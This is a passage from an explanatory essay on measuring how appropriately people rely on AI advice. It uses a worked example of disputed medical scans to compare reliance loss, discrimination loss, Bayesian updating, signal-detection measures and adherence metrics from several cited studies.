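So far, every error has cost the same. In medicine, missing a disease is often worse than raising a false alarm. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give a correct decision a payoff of zero and subtract one cost for a false positive, c_FP, and another for a false negative, c_FN. If p is the probability of disease, the ideal decision-maker treats the patient as diseased when

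p / (1 − p) > c_FP / c_FN

If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, this happens whenever p is above 1/6, or about 17%. The same reasoning can reveal how much worse someone considers one error than the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his risk were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a survey of 1,018 European women in which over 60% would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. Taken at face value, their answers imply that they would accept six or seven false alarms for each cancer found.

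To apply a cost ratio of five to the disputed scans, we need to know which answer the AI gave. Suppose the scans divide like this:

| Disputed scans | AI's answer | Person's answer | Number | Actually diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | diseased | healthy | 10 | 8 |
| Clear | healthy | diseased | 10 | 2 |
| Blurred | diseased | healthy | 5 | 2 |
| Blurred | healthy | diseased | 5 | 4 |

The AI is still right on 16 clear scans and 3 blurred ones, and when all errors cost the same, the best rule is still to follow it on clear scans only. But at least 20% of the scans in every row are diseased, which is above the new threshold of 17%. The ideal decision-maker should therefore side with whichever party says "diseased". If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 5, the rules compare as follows:

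| Rule for disputed scans | False alarms | Missed diseases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the person | 9 | 10 | 59 |
| Always follow the AI | 5 | 6 | 35 |
| Follow the AI on clear scans only | 3 | 4 | 23 |
| Follow whichever says "diseased" | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The table leaves out errors that the person and the AI share, because they add the same cost under every rule. The new best rule has the lowest cost, even though it gets only 76 of the 100 scans right, fewer than always following the AI. It adopts the AI's answer on 15 of the 30 disputed scans, so γ^r falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

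The best rule now adopts AI answers at the same rate as the person. The person under-relied on the AI when all errors counted equally, but the same decisions now give them the appropriate rate of reliance. They still don't follow the best rule, because 11 of the 15 AI answers they adopt are right, compared with 10 of the 15 that the rule adopts.

Any judgement of a person's reliance assumes a payoff. It should be the one the person was trying to maximise, but in experiments it often isn't. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions. Only 7 consistently scored those decisions by the rule they used to reward participants.

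People may also care about effort, which their employer's payoff leaves out. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work out their own at some cost in time and concentration. The person does best by accepting whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − effort / (reward + penalty)

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right. Suppose a right answer earns 10 pence, a wrong one loses 10 pence, and the effort of solving a case feels like a cost of 2 pence. The person will then accept advice from an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than they are. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, and blame the incentives because the person is behaving rationally. Judged by accuracy alone, the person does over-rely. Judged by their own payoff, they don't.

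The model does not fit Guo and colleagues' definition exactly, because a person who saves the effort never forms an unaided judgement. But it implies that, in practice, employers can change reliance by changing what they pay for. In an experiment with 180 people, Holstein and colleagues reduced overreliance by paying a bonus for correct independent answers on images where the AI had low confidence. A smaller bonus on every image led some participants to sacrifice accuracy for the bonus.

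### Knowledge that no real person has

The ideal decision-maker knows that the AI is right on 80% of the disputed scans that are clear and 30% of those that are blurred. Real doctors rarely know these rates, and they also miss things in the scan that an ideal observer would notice. Comparing them with someone who has neither limitation may seem unfair.

Hullman and colleagues reply that the ideal decision-maker is a standard for interpreting people's behaviour, not a prediction of it. Wu and colleagues likewise say that their framework is useful whether or not real people act rationally. These arguments are a good defence of R as a measure of how much the available information could have been worth. They do not justify criticising someone for falling short of R when that person had no way of working out the best decision.

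Hullman and colleagues accept this second point and turn it into a rule for experiments. Researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if the experiment gave those people enough information to identify the best decision in principle. Of the 39 studies, 7 did so in every condition and 3 more in some conditions. In the speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues, some workers received no information about the model's accuracy before they had to decide whether to follow it. They could not have known γ^r for those early decisions, although a researcher could calculate it afterwards.

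The rule also affects which standard applies to the scans. If the person knows only that the AI is right 79% of the time and that they themselves are right 71%, they should follow the AI in every disagreement, so γ^r is 1. Before holding them to 0.67, a researcher would have to let them learn that the AI does badly on blurred scans, perhaps through practice cases that show the correct answers.

Even when no individual has this knowledge, an institution might be able to get it from its records. Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and compared their answers with the pooled opinion of five specialists. They measured accuracy on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation of diseased from healthy cases. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A simple statistical model that used only a radiologist's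 unaided estimate and the AI's scored 0.88, better than 86% of them, though this score may be slightly too high because the researchers fitted the model to the same cases. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' own accuracy on average, even though they had studied 50 example cases with its output.

Records don't help with a new system or a new use, where nobody yet knows how good the AI's answers are. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a rational person in this position who is estimating a number. The person knows how accurate their own estimates are and how they relate to the AI's, but not how closely the AI's estimates track the truth. Byun and Wilder ask when this person can use the AI in a way that never does worse, on average, than ignoring it and sometimes does better.

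The answer depends on whether the person and the AI tend to make the same errors. If they do not, and the person can assume that the AI's estimates are at least somewhat related to the truth, giving those estimates a small weight is certain to help. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, the person may not know whether to move towards the AI's estimate or away from it. Byun and Wilder prove that a guaranteed improvement then exists only if

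c < δ × (error variance of the person's estimates / total variance of the person's estimates)

Here c is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If a quarter of the variance in the person's estimates is error, c must be less than a quarter of δ. For an expert, whose estimates contain less error, c must be an even smaller fraction of δ. Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of language models and found that the two sets of errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

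Despite this result, someone willing to estimate how good an unfamiliar AI probably is can still expect to gain from its advice, because a higher expected payoff is a much weaker requirement than a guarantee against every possibility. But their best rate of adoption then depends on that estimate, and it may differ from the γ^r that a researcher calculates once the correct answers are known.

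## How does the definition separate adopting advice from updating beliefs?

A person who receives AI advice revises their estimate of which answer is right and then chooses an answer. The reliance level γ depends only on the choice. Someone who has judged a scan healthy might become much less sure when the AI calls it diseased, but still submit "healthy".

Guo and colleagues want to separate the two steps because they call for different remedies. Someone may follow bad advice because they misjudge how often the AI is right, in which case publishing its accuracy on past cases could help. Someone else may know its accuracy but not make the effort to weigh it against the scan in front of them. Better incentives, or a design that makes people stop and think, would help that person more than another accuracy figure. Under the conventional definition, there is no difference between the two people,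 since both accepted a wrong answer.

### A belief can move without changing the answer

Bayes' rule gives the size of the first step. Suppose a reader thinks a scan has a 10% chance of showing disease, and the AI then classifies it as diseased. Among scans that look like this one to the reader, the AI's answer is "diseased" for 80% of those that are diseased and 20% of those that are healthy. Out of 1,000 such scans, 100 are diseased and 900 are healthy, so the AI calls 80 of the first group and 180 of the second group diseased. Disease is present in 80 of these 260 scans:

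Pr(diseased | AI says "diseased") = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.31

The reader's estimate has tripled, but "healthy" is still the more likely answer. If all errors are equally bad, the reader should keep that answer. Keeping it counts as a rejection in the calculation of γ, just as it would if the reader had ignored the AI.

A second reader starts at 45% and consults a weaker system, which answers "diseased" for 60% of diseased scans and 40% of healthy ones. If it answers "diseased", the same formula raises the reader's belief to 55%. That is a change of only 10 points, compared with 21 for the first reader, but this reader should switch, and the switch counts as an adoption in γ.

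Whether to adopt the advice also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops from 50% to about 17%. The first reader's estimate is now above it, so they should switch even though their beliefs have not changed. A researcher who knows only the choices therefore cannot infer the beliefs behind them.

The condition "among scans that look like this one" is easy to overlook. Suppose the AI calls 50% of the diseased scans of this kind and 40% of the healthy ones diseased. The first reader's estimate should then rise only from 10% to 12%. A reader who used the AI's overall accuracy instead would raise the estimate far too much.

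### How far people's beliefs move

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), measured beliefs before and after the advice. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI system's assessment of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. The payment scheme rewarded honest estimates. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs.

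The largest revisions came from participants who had been almost certain of the opposite answer to the AI's. When they had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less and the AI answered "over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. When they had put it at 90% or more and the AI answered "under 21", the average fell from 97.6% to 77.6%. Both averages stayed on their original side of 50%, so on average these large revisions did not change the answer. Participants who started just across the 50% line from the AI's answer moved by only about 8 points, but a change that small could reverse an answer, for example by taking an estimate from 45% to 53%.

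The 31.8% figure is an average, and participants left their estimate unchanged in 78.6% of all rounds, so some of those who did revise it may have gone well past 50%.

These revisions also differ from what Bayes' rule implies. The AI answered "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not. If its errors were unrelated to the participants' own impressions, someone who started at 10% should have moved to 23%, and anyone who started lower should have ended below 23%. The observed average was higher. Someone who started between 40% and 50% should have moved by 23 to 25 points, roughly three times as far as people did. Participants seem to have overreacted when they were nearly certain and underreacted otherwise. Those who reported 2% may have been less certain than they said.

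Kovach and colleagues found that a simple rule describes the averages well. When the advice contradicts people's estimate, they close a fixed share of the gap between that estimate and 50%, and when it confirms their estimate, they do not move. The best-fitting share was 56%. Someone who followed this rule exactly would never get past 50%, so if they always chose the likelier answer, their γ would be 0 however far their beliefs moved.

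A more flexible version of the rule fits slightly better. In this version, people who receive an "over 21" recommendation close 41% of the gap between their initial estimate and 68%, so anyone who starts above about 37% ends up above 50%, on the AI's side. Neither rule describes everyone, and a distorted form of Bayes' rule fits about a third of participants better than the flexible version does. The share of estimates on the correct side of 50% rose from 62% to 66%, so some participants probably changed sides.

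Beliefs also change when the AI agrees with the person, and γ leaves out these cases. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer to classify 15 images each as benign or cancerous. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, saw the AI's answer, and then gave both again. The AI matched their first answer in half of the 750 trials. In those trials, participants switched answers only six times, and when they kept their answer, their confidence rose by an average of 14 points.

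In the other half of the trials, participants adopted the AI's answer 53% of the time, a γ of 0.53. Those who kept their own answer became less confident. Those who switched were only about 2 points less confident in their new answer than they had been in their original one, but this difference understates how much their beliefs changed. A person who goes from 60% sure of "benign" to 58% sure of "cancer" has raised their estimate of cancer from 40% to 58%.

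When participants and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, participants who had no information about the AI's certainty became 13 points more confident. Cao and colleagues told another group how many of 100 similar images the AI would call benign and how many of those would actually be benign. In that group, confidence in shared wrong answers fell by 2.5 points. But how the AI's certainty was displayed made no detectable difference to how often people switched to wrong advice, which ranged from 44% to 61% across the four groups. Only 86 trials offered a chance to switch to wrong advice, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

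Each additional ten points of initial confidence reduced the odds of switching to the AI's recommendation by about a third. Updating a belief and adopting advice are distinct steps, but adopting the advice usually depends on updating the belief first.

### Two ways to lose payoff

Most experiments record choices and not beliefs, so Guo and colleagues look for traces of the two steps in the payoffs. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who must adopt the AI's answer in a fixed share of disagreements. The mis-reliant benchmark, R^m, is the highest expected payoff attainable under that restriction. The share is normally the γ of the person under study:

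R^m(γ) = the highest expected payoff of any decision rule for which Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H) = γ

The ideal decision-maker ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI's answer is expected to do than the person's, then accepts AI answers from the top of the list until they have used up their quota.

In the example, the AI is right on 80% of the disputed clear scans and the person on 20%, so adopting the AI's answer on one adds 0.6 right answers on average. On a disputed blurred scan, the AI is right 30% of the time and the person 70%, so adopting its answer loses 0.4. The person adopted 15 AI answers. An ideal decision-maker with the same quota would use all 15 on clear scans and get 12 of them right. Keeping the person's answers would add 1 right answer on the other 5 clear scans and 7 on the 10 blurred ones. With the 60 scans that both the person and the AI got right, R^m is 80.

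The same calculation works for any quota:

| AI answers adopted | γ | R^m | Shortfall from R (83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 77 | 6 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 80 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 83 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.83 | 81 | 2 |
| 30 | 1 | 79 | 4 |

R^m peaks at the appropriate reliance level and falls on both sides, more steeply for under-reliance. Adopting five too few AI answers lowers R^m by 3 scans, while adopting five too many lowers it by 2.

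Guo and colleagues use R^m to divide the gap between the rational benchmark R and the observed payoff B into two parts:

Reliance loss = (R − R^m) / Δ

Discrimination loss = (R^m − B) / Δ

Reliance loss is the payoff lost by adopting AI advice at the wrong overall rate. Discrimination loss is the payoff lost by adopting it in the wrong cases, at a given overall rate. Signal detection theory makes a similar division between a person's readiness to say yes and their ability to tell when they should. Both losses are in units of Δ, which is 4 scans in the example.

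The person scored 78. Their reliance loss is (83 − 80)/4, or 0.75, and their discrimination loss is (80 − 78)/4, or 0.50. Suppose that 13 of the 15 AI answers they adopted were on clear scans and 2 were on blurred ones. At the average rates, 11 of these answers would be right and 4 wrong, which matches the person's record. Moving the two adoptions from blurred scans to clear ones would add one correct answer each, and these two answers account for the discrimination loss. Adopting the AI's answer on the remaining five clear scans would add 0.6 of a correct answer each, or three in total, which accounts for the reliance loss.

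The losses add up to 1.25, which is more than 1, because they are shares of Δ, the distance from the baseline R_0 to R, and the person scored below the baseline. A person who scores exactly R_0 has losses that add up to 1, so a total below 1 means that the team achieved complementary performance. When Δ is small, losing even a few answers makes the losses very large, and when Δ is zero, neither loss is defined.

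Suppose a second reader adopts the right number of AI answers, 20 of the 30, but chooses them at random. On average, they correctly answer two-thirds of the 19 scans on which the AI is right and one-third of the 11 on which their own answer is right. That adds 16.3 correct answers, for a total score of about 76.3. Their γ equals γ^r, so they have no reliance loss, and Guo and colleagues' definition classes their reliance as appropriate. Their discrimination loss is (83 − 76.3)/4, or about 1.67. They score lower than the reader who under-relied on the AI, and they would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

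### Two readers with the same blind spot

The reader with the hat might have used it because they cannot tell a clear scan from a blurred one. Another reader who also cannot tell them apart, but knows that the AI is usually right when the two disagree, sensibly follows the AI every time and scores 79. Their γ is 1, so they over-rely on the AI, and their reliance loss is (83 − 79)/4, or 1. Their discrimination loss is zero because there is only one way to adopt all 30 answers.

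Neither reader knows which scans were blurred, but this appears entirely as discrimination loss for one and entirely as reliance loss for the other. If a manager saw the second result and told that reader to rely on the AI less, the reader would have to guess which ten AI answers to reject, and their score would drop to 76.3.

The two losses therefore separate how often people adopt advice from which advice they adopt. Guo and colleagues make the stronger claim that the losses separate reliance from the difficulty of telling cases apart and forming accurate beliefs. The arithmetic holds for any set of decisions, but we cannot tell from it whether a person went wrong in forming a belief or in acting on it.

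Reliance loss also does not measure the benefit of correcting the adoption rate alone. R^m assumes perfect sorting, so reliance loss is what an ideal sorter would lose at the person's rate. The person in the example has a reliance loss of 3 scans and adopted 5 too few AI answers. They kept their own answer on 7 clear scans and 8 blurred ones. If they adopted 5 more AI answers at random from these 15, they would gain about a third of a scan on average. They would recover all 3 only if the 5 were all on clear scans, which requires the skill that discrimination loss is supposed to measure.

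### When a wrong rate comes from a wrong belief

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, show how beliefs about an AI system can determine how often people adopt its answers. They gave 545 Americans five transcripts from a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed which contestant was genuine in each transcript, then saw an AI system's guesses and could switch to them. Depending on the group, the AI was right about one, two or three of the five. Half of the participants were told this number before deciding whether to switch.

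In the model, people switch to the AI's recommendation if they think the AI is more likely to be right than they are. Those who did not know the AI's accuracy expected it to be right about three times out of five, whichever system they had.

| AI's accuracy | Participants' own accuracy | Switched, accuracy unknown | Switched, accuracy known | Change in accuracy, AI's accuracy unknown | Change in accuracy, AI's accuracy known |
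|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | no real change |
| 40% | 41% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 37% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

The switching figures are shares of all transcripts, including those where the participant and the AI already agreed, so γ would be higher. The two-point changes in the middle row are not statistically significant.

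People with the worst system adopted too many of its answers because they believed it was three times as accurate as it was. Once they knew its actual accuracy, they switched to its answers less often, and switching no longer hurt their results.

Participants already judged the best system's accuracy correctly, and disclosing it made no difference. Yet those who knew the system was right 60% of the time finished with an accuracy of only 46%. They were also about 60% confident in their own guesses, which were right 37% of the time. If people switch only when they think the AI is the better guesser, this overconfidence probably explains much of the shortfall, despite their accurate view of the AI.

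In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, half of the participants learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and how often it was right for people over and under 21. They revised their estimates in almost the same way as everyone else. They also did not fully absorb the figure, and afterwards put the AI's accuracy at 68%. This result need not contradict the benefit of disclosure, because the AI was somewhat better than people assumed. Participants without the information put its accuracy at 67% on average. In the lie-detection experiment, disclosure reduced switching only when the system was worse than people expected.

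Beliefs still mattered for individuals in that experiment. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate moved further towards its answers, and those more confident in their own estimates moved less. Kovach and colleagues asked about both beliefs only at the end, so people may have adjusted these reports to fit what they had done.

Bhattacharya and colleagues had the same worry, since most of their participants also described their expectations after deciding whether to switch. They asked additional groups about their expectations before showing them the AI's guesses, and the average was again about three out of five. However, asking first changed how often people switched to the worst system's answers. A study that measures both expectations and switching may therefore affect whether people switch by asking what they expect.

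### What radiologists got wrong

In the chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues asked the radiologists for both the probability of each condition and a decision on whether to treat or follow up. The radiologists' probabilities were 18% closer to the AI's when they could see its predictions than when they couldn't. So they took the AI's predictions into account, even though doing so made them no more accurate on average.

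The average conceals gains and losses that cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped radiologists who were unsure, and harmed those who had been confident that a condition was absent. They also helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and harmed when the AI itself was unsure. Both patterns appeared in the decisions as well as in the probabilities. More information can't harm a person who updates correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake in the way the radiologists revised their beliefs. They described this with a version of Bayes' rule in which people can give the wrong weight to either source:

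log(odds after advice) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds before advice)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if they did not. An ideal decision-maker has b and d both equal to 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own, so b was smaller than d, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. The radiologists also made an error the paper calls signal dependence neglect: they treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray. A doctor who makes this mistake counts a shadow on the X-ray twice if the AI also reacted to it.

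Agarwal and colleagues prove that the first mistake alone does no harm if people weight their own evidence correctly. The doctor's estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough. As a result, the doctor changes too few decisions, but an ideal decision-maker would also have made each of those changes. The second mistake can lead the doctor to change a decision they should have left alone.

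In Guo and colleagues' terms, automation neglect would tend to make γ too low, while signal dependence neglect would lead people to adopt AI answers in the wrong cases. Both are errors of belief, and people can make either one while still choosing the answer that looks best to them. This is more evidence against treating reliance loss as a fault in choosing and discrimination loss as a fault in believing. Agarwal and colleagues could distinguish the two kinds of neglect only because they asked radiologists for probabilities and had many of them assess the same patients with and without the AI.

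### One figure, several causes

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination loss has more than one possible cause. A person may misjudge either the AI's chance of being right or their own. Guo and colleagues also mention lack of effort as a possible cause when discussing why people fail to use what they know.

In the example, the person adopted the AI's answer on the two blurred scans. They may have thought that the AI was good at reading blurred scans, or known that it was not but thought that they were even worse, or been in a hurry and not noticed the blur. The discrimination loss is 0.50 in all three cases, but the person needs something different in each. In the first case they need to see the AI's record on blurred scans, in the second they need to see their own record, and in the third they need more time or a better reason to look.

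Researchers can narrow down the causes of the loss by asking people to estimate their own accuracy and the AI's, as Bhattacharya and colleagues did, or by changing one thing at a time. If the loss shrinks when people learn the AI's accuracy on each kind of scan, a mistaken view of the AI probably caused part of it. But the information could also have helped by prompting people to look more carefully.

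Guo and colleagues also concede that, in practice, reducing one loss will probably affect the other. Suppose the person in the example learns that the AI is unreliable on blurred scans and stops adopting its answers there, but changes nothing else. They now adopt 13 AI answers, all on clear scans, and their expected score rises from 78 to 78.8. Their discrimination loss falls from 0.50 to zero, because no other choice of 13 answers would give a higher expected score. But their γ falls from 0.50 to 0.43, further below the appropriate level, and their reliance loss rises from 0.75 to 1.05. A researcher who tracked only the reliance loss would conclude that the change had done harm.

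## How does this measure differ from the others in use?

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments that measured it from people's behaviour and sorted them into three groups. Ten used the conventional definition. Ten took what the review calls the appropriateness view, which covers only cases where either the person's first answer or the advice is right, but not both. Two took the dominance view, which concerns how much an AI system changes people's decisions and whether the changes are for the better.

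Most of the experiments reported several measures. The table shows how many used each one, and what it comes to for the 100 scans.

| Measure | Studies (of 22) | Calculation for the 100 scans | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 | 78 right out of 100 | 0.78 |
| Over-reliance, conventional sense | 13 | 14 accepted out of 21 wrong recommendations | 0.67 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | 11 out of 19 | 0.58 |
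| Relative self-reliance | 9 | 7 out of 11 | 0.64 |
| Under-reliance, conventional sense | 8 | 8 rejected out of 79 right recommendations | 0.10 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 | 85 out of 100 | 0.85 |
| Switch fraction | 8 | 15 out of 30 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy after an initial disagreement | 5 | 18 right out of 30 | 0.60 |

Only the switch fraction equals γ. Raees and Papangelis do not count it as a measure of appropriate reliance because it ignores whether the advice was right, and they excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. Guo and colleagues also don't judge reliance by the rate alone. They compare it with the rate of an ideal decision-maker, a comparison missing from all three views.

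On scans where the person and the AI gave different answers, the person in the example accepts 4 of 11 wrong recommendations (0.36) and rejects 8 of 19 right ones (0.42). The conventional measures also include scans on which they gave the same answer. This raises the over-reliance rate to 0.67 and lowers the under-reliance rate to 0.10, so the person seems far too accepting.

### Splitting disagreements by who was right

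Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned this split into a pair of measures:

Relative AI reliance = right advice adopted after a wrong first answer / all right advice received after a wrong first answer

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

In the example, these are 11/19 (0.58) and 7/11 (0.64). Schemmer and colleagues leave out matching answers for much the same reason as Guo and colleagues, which is that nobody can observe whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. They also give an ethical reason for recording the person's first answer. If a doctor misses a cancer, it matters whether the AI's advice led her to abandon the right diagnosis or she would have missed it anyway.

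A perfect score is 1 on both measures, but Schemmer and colleagues expect that nobody will reach it in practice, because some of an AI system's errors follow no pattern that a person could recognise. In the example, even the ideal decision-maker, who follows the AI on clear scans only, adopts 16 of the 19 right recommendations and 4 of the 11 wrong ones, for scores of 0.84 and 0.64. The real person's relative self-reliance is also 0.64. A researcher who compared that score with 1 might try to train the person to reject more wrong advice, although the person falls short of the ideal decision-maker only in adopting too little right advice.

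Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if it produces complementary performance and inappropriate if it does not. Their classification can differ from Guo and colleagues' in both directions. Someone who adopts 20 of the 30 disputed AI answers at random has exactly the reliance level Guo and colleagues call appropriate, but scores about 76 and so fails Schemmer and colleagues' test. A decision-maker who sees only the two answers and not the scan can do no better than follow the AI every time. They also fail the test, because their score of 79 only equals the AI's.

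Schemmer and colleagues used the two measures in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, saw the AI's answer after each one and could then change their own. Half of the participants also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. The AI was right on 86% of ordinary reviews, but the researchers chose the 16 so that it was right on half.

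| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in relative AI reliance was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the small fall in relative self-reliance was not significant (p = 0.54). Neither group achieved complementary performance.

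People who saw no explanation rejected 71.9% of wrong advice but also 70.4% of right advice, which suggests they were reluctant to change their minds. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 71.9% as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice. With explanations, the gap between the two rejection rates grew from 1.5 percentage points to 8.3. This wider gap is better evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, and the accuracy figures support it. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points with explanations and fell by 1.6 without them, a significant difference. Adopting more of the AI's answers indiscriminately would not have raised accuracy, because the AI was right on only half of the reviews.

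### Hits, false alarms and the tendency to accept

Signal detection theory can separate reluctance from poor judgement. *Beyond AI advice* applies it to disagreements by counting adopted advice as a hit when the advice is right and a false alarm when it is wrong. The person in the example has a hit rate of 11/19, or 0.58, and a false alarm rate of 4/11, or 0.36. When a question has only two answers, the hit rate equals relative AI reliance, and the false alarm rate equals 1 minus relative self-reliance.

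The theory assumes that each conflicting recommendation strikes the person as more or less convincing. Right recommendations are more convincing on average, but both kinds vary, in two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The person adopts any recommendation that is more convincing than some cut-off. Two quantities then describe their behaviour:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

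The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination ability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is 0 for someone who adopts right and wrong advice equally often. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive for someone who tends to reject advice and negative for someone who tends to accept it.

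In the example, z(0.58) is 0.20 and z(0.36) is −0.35, so d′ is about 0.55 and c about 0.07. The person can somewhat tell right advice from wrong and is very slightly reluctant to accept advice. The ideal decision-maker has a d′ of 1.35. For the hotel reviews, d′ calculated from the group averages is roughly 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with them.

Extreme behaviour can leave d′ and c undefined. Someone who accepts every recommendation has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 1, for which z is infinite. It is reasonable for d′ to be undefined here, since a person who always accepts gives no evidence of whether they could tell good advice from bad.

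*Beyond AI advice* covers ten datasets, in which people and AI systems disagreed on about a third of cases. When they disagreed, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4, meaning people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.6, meaning they were reluctant to accept either.

The balance between the two problems varied by task. When people judged hotel reviews, they were right 51% of the time alone and the AI 87%, so accepting more advice would by itself have helped them a great deal. When they judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, they were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and their response bias was close to neutral. Accepting more or less advice would have helped them little, and they needed to get better at recognising when the AI was right.

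### How the two rates combine into γ

The reliance level is an average of the hit rate and the false alarm rate. In a disagreement over a two-answer question, exactly one party is right. Let q be the share of disagreements in which it is the AI. The person adopts the AI's answer at the hit rate in those cases and at the false alarm rate in the rest, so

γ = q × hit rate + (1 − q) × false alarm rate

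In the example, q is 19/30, and γ is (19/30 × 11/19) + (11/30 × 4/11), which is 0.5. In the ten datasets, the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements, which makes γ about 0.29.

γ can therefore change while both rates stay the same. Suppose a doctor adopts 90% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice when she disagrees with an AI system. If the system is right in 90% of their disagreements, her γ is 0.83. If the hospital switches to a system that is right in only 30% of their disagreements, her γ falls to 0.41, although she judges advice as well as before.

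This is a drawback when comparing the doctor's skill across systems. The two separate rates are better for this. The drawback matters less for Guo and colleagues, because the appropriate level of reliance usually falls too when the AI is right less often. In practice, the separate rates may also change with the system, since Yin and colleagues found that people switch more often when they believe a model is more accurate.

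The response bias has a different weakness, which is that zero is not always the best value. *Beyond AI advice* notes that a tendency to accept improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. If all errors cost the same, the theory puts the best cut-off at

c = ln[(1 − q) / q] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the person in the example, this is ln(11/19)/0.55, or about −1.0. With that cut-off and no improvement in discrimination, they would adopt about 85% of the AI's differing answers and get about 79.6 scans right instead of 78.

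The 85% is well above the appropriate reliance level of 67%. The ideal decision-maker can reject a third of the AI's answers because they know which third to reject. The real person is worse at telling good advice from bad, so they would do better to defer more often. γ^r can therefore be a poor target for someone who cannot yet judge advice as well as the ideal decision-maker, although the exact figure depends on assuming two equal bell curves.

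### Counting adherence to all advice

All the measures that split disagreements require an unaided judgement. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) does not use one. It studies concurrent protocols, in which the person sees the AI's answer from the start, because many real decisions work that way and because people who have already committed to an answer may cling to it.

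Without a first answer, Schoeffer and colleagues cannot tell which cases were disagreements. They measure adherence as the share of all recommendations that match the final decision, which is the agreement fraction under another name. They then divide both adherence and its opposite, overriding, by whether the person was right to do it:

Final accuracy = correct adherence + correct overrides

In the example, the person adheres to 85 recommendations, of which 71 are right, and overrides 15, of which 7 are wrong. They therefore make 71 + 7 = 78 correct decisions out of 100, an accuracy of 78%.

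Schoeffer and colleagues use this sum to show that the same amount of reliance can lead to decisions of very different quality. Suppose an AI is right on 7 of 10 questions and a person follows it on 7, so their adherence is 70%. If they follow the 7 right answers and override the 3 wrong ones, they score 100%. Each time they follow a wrong answer instead of a right one, their score drops by 20 percentage points, so they score 40% if they follow all 3 wrong answers.

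They also suggest defining over-reliance simply as adherence greater than the AI's accuracy. Someone who follows more recommendations than the AI got right must be following some wrong ones. By this standard, the person in the example over-relies on the AI, since they adhere to 85% of its recommendations and 79% are right. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, the same person under-relies on it, because 0.5 is below 0.67.

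The ideal decision-maker misses Schoeffer and colleagues' standard by even more. They follow the AI on the 70 scans where the two answers match and on 20 of the others, so their adherence is 90%. Matching adherence to the AI's accuracy is a sensible target only for someone who can spot all of the AI's errors. The ideal decision-maker can't, because nothing alerts them to the mistake on the ten scans that they and the AI both misread.

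### When more adherence looks like better judgement

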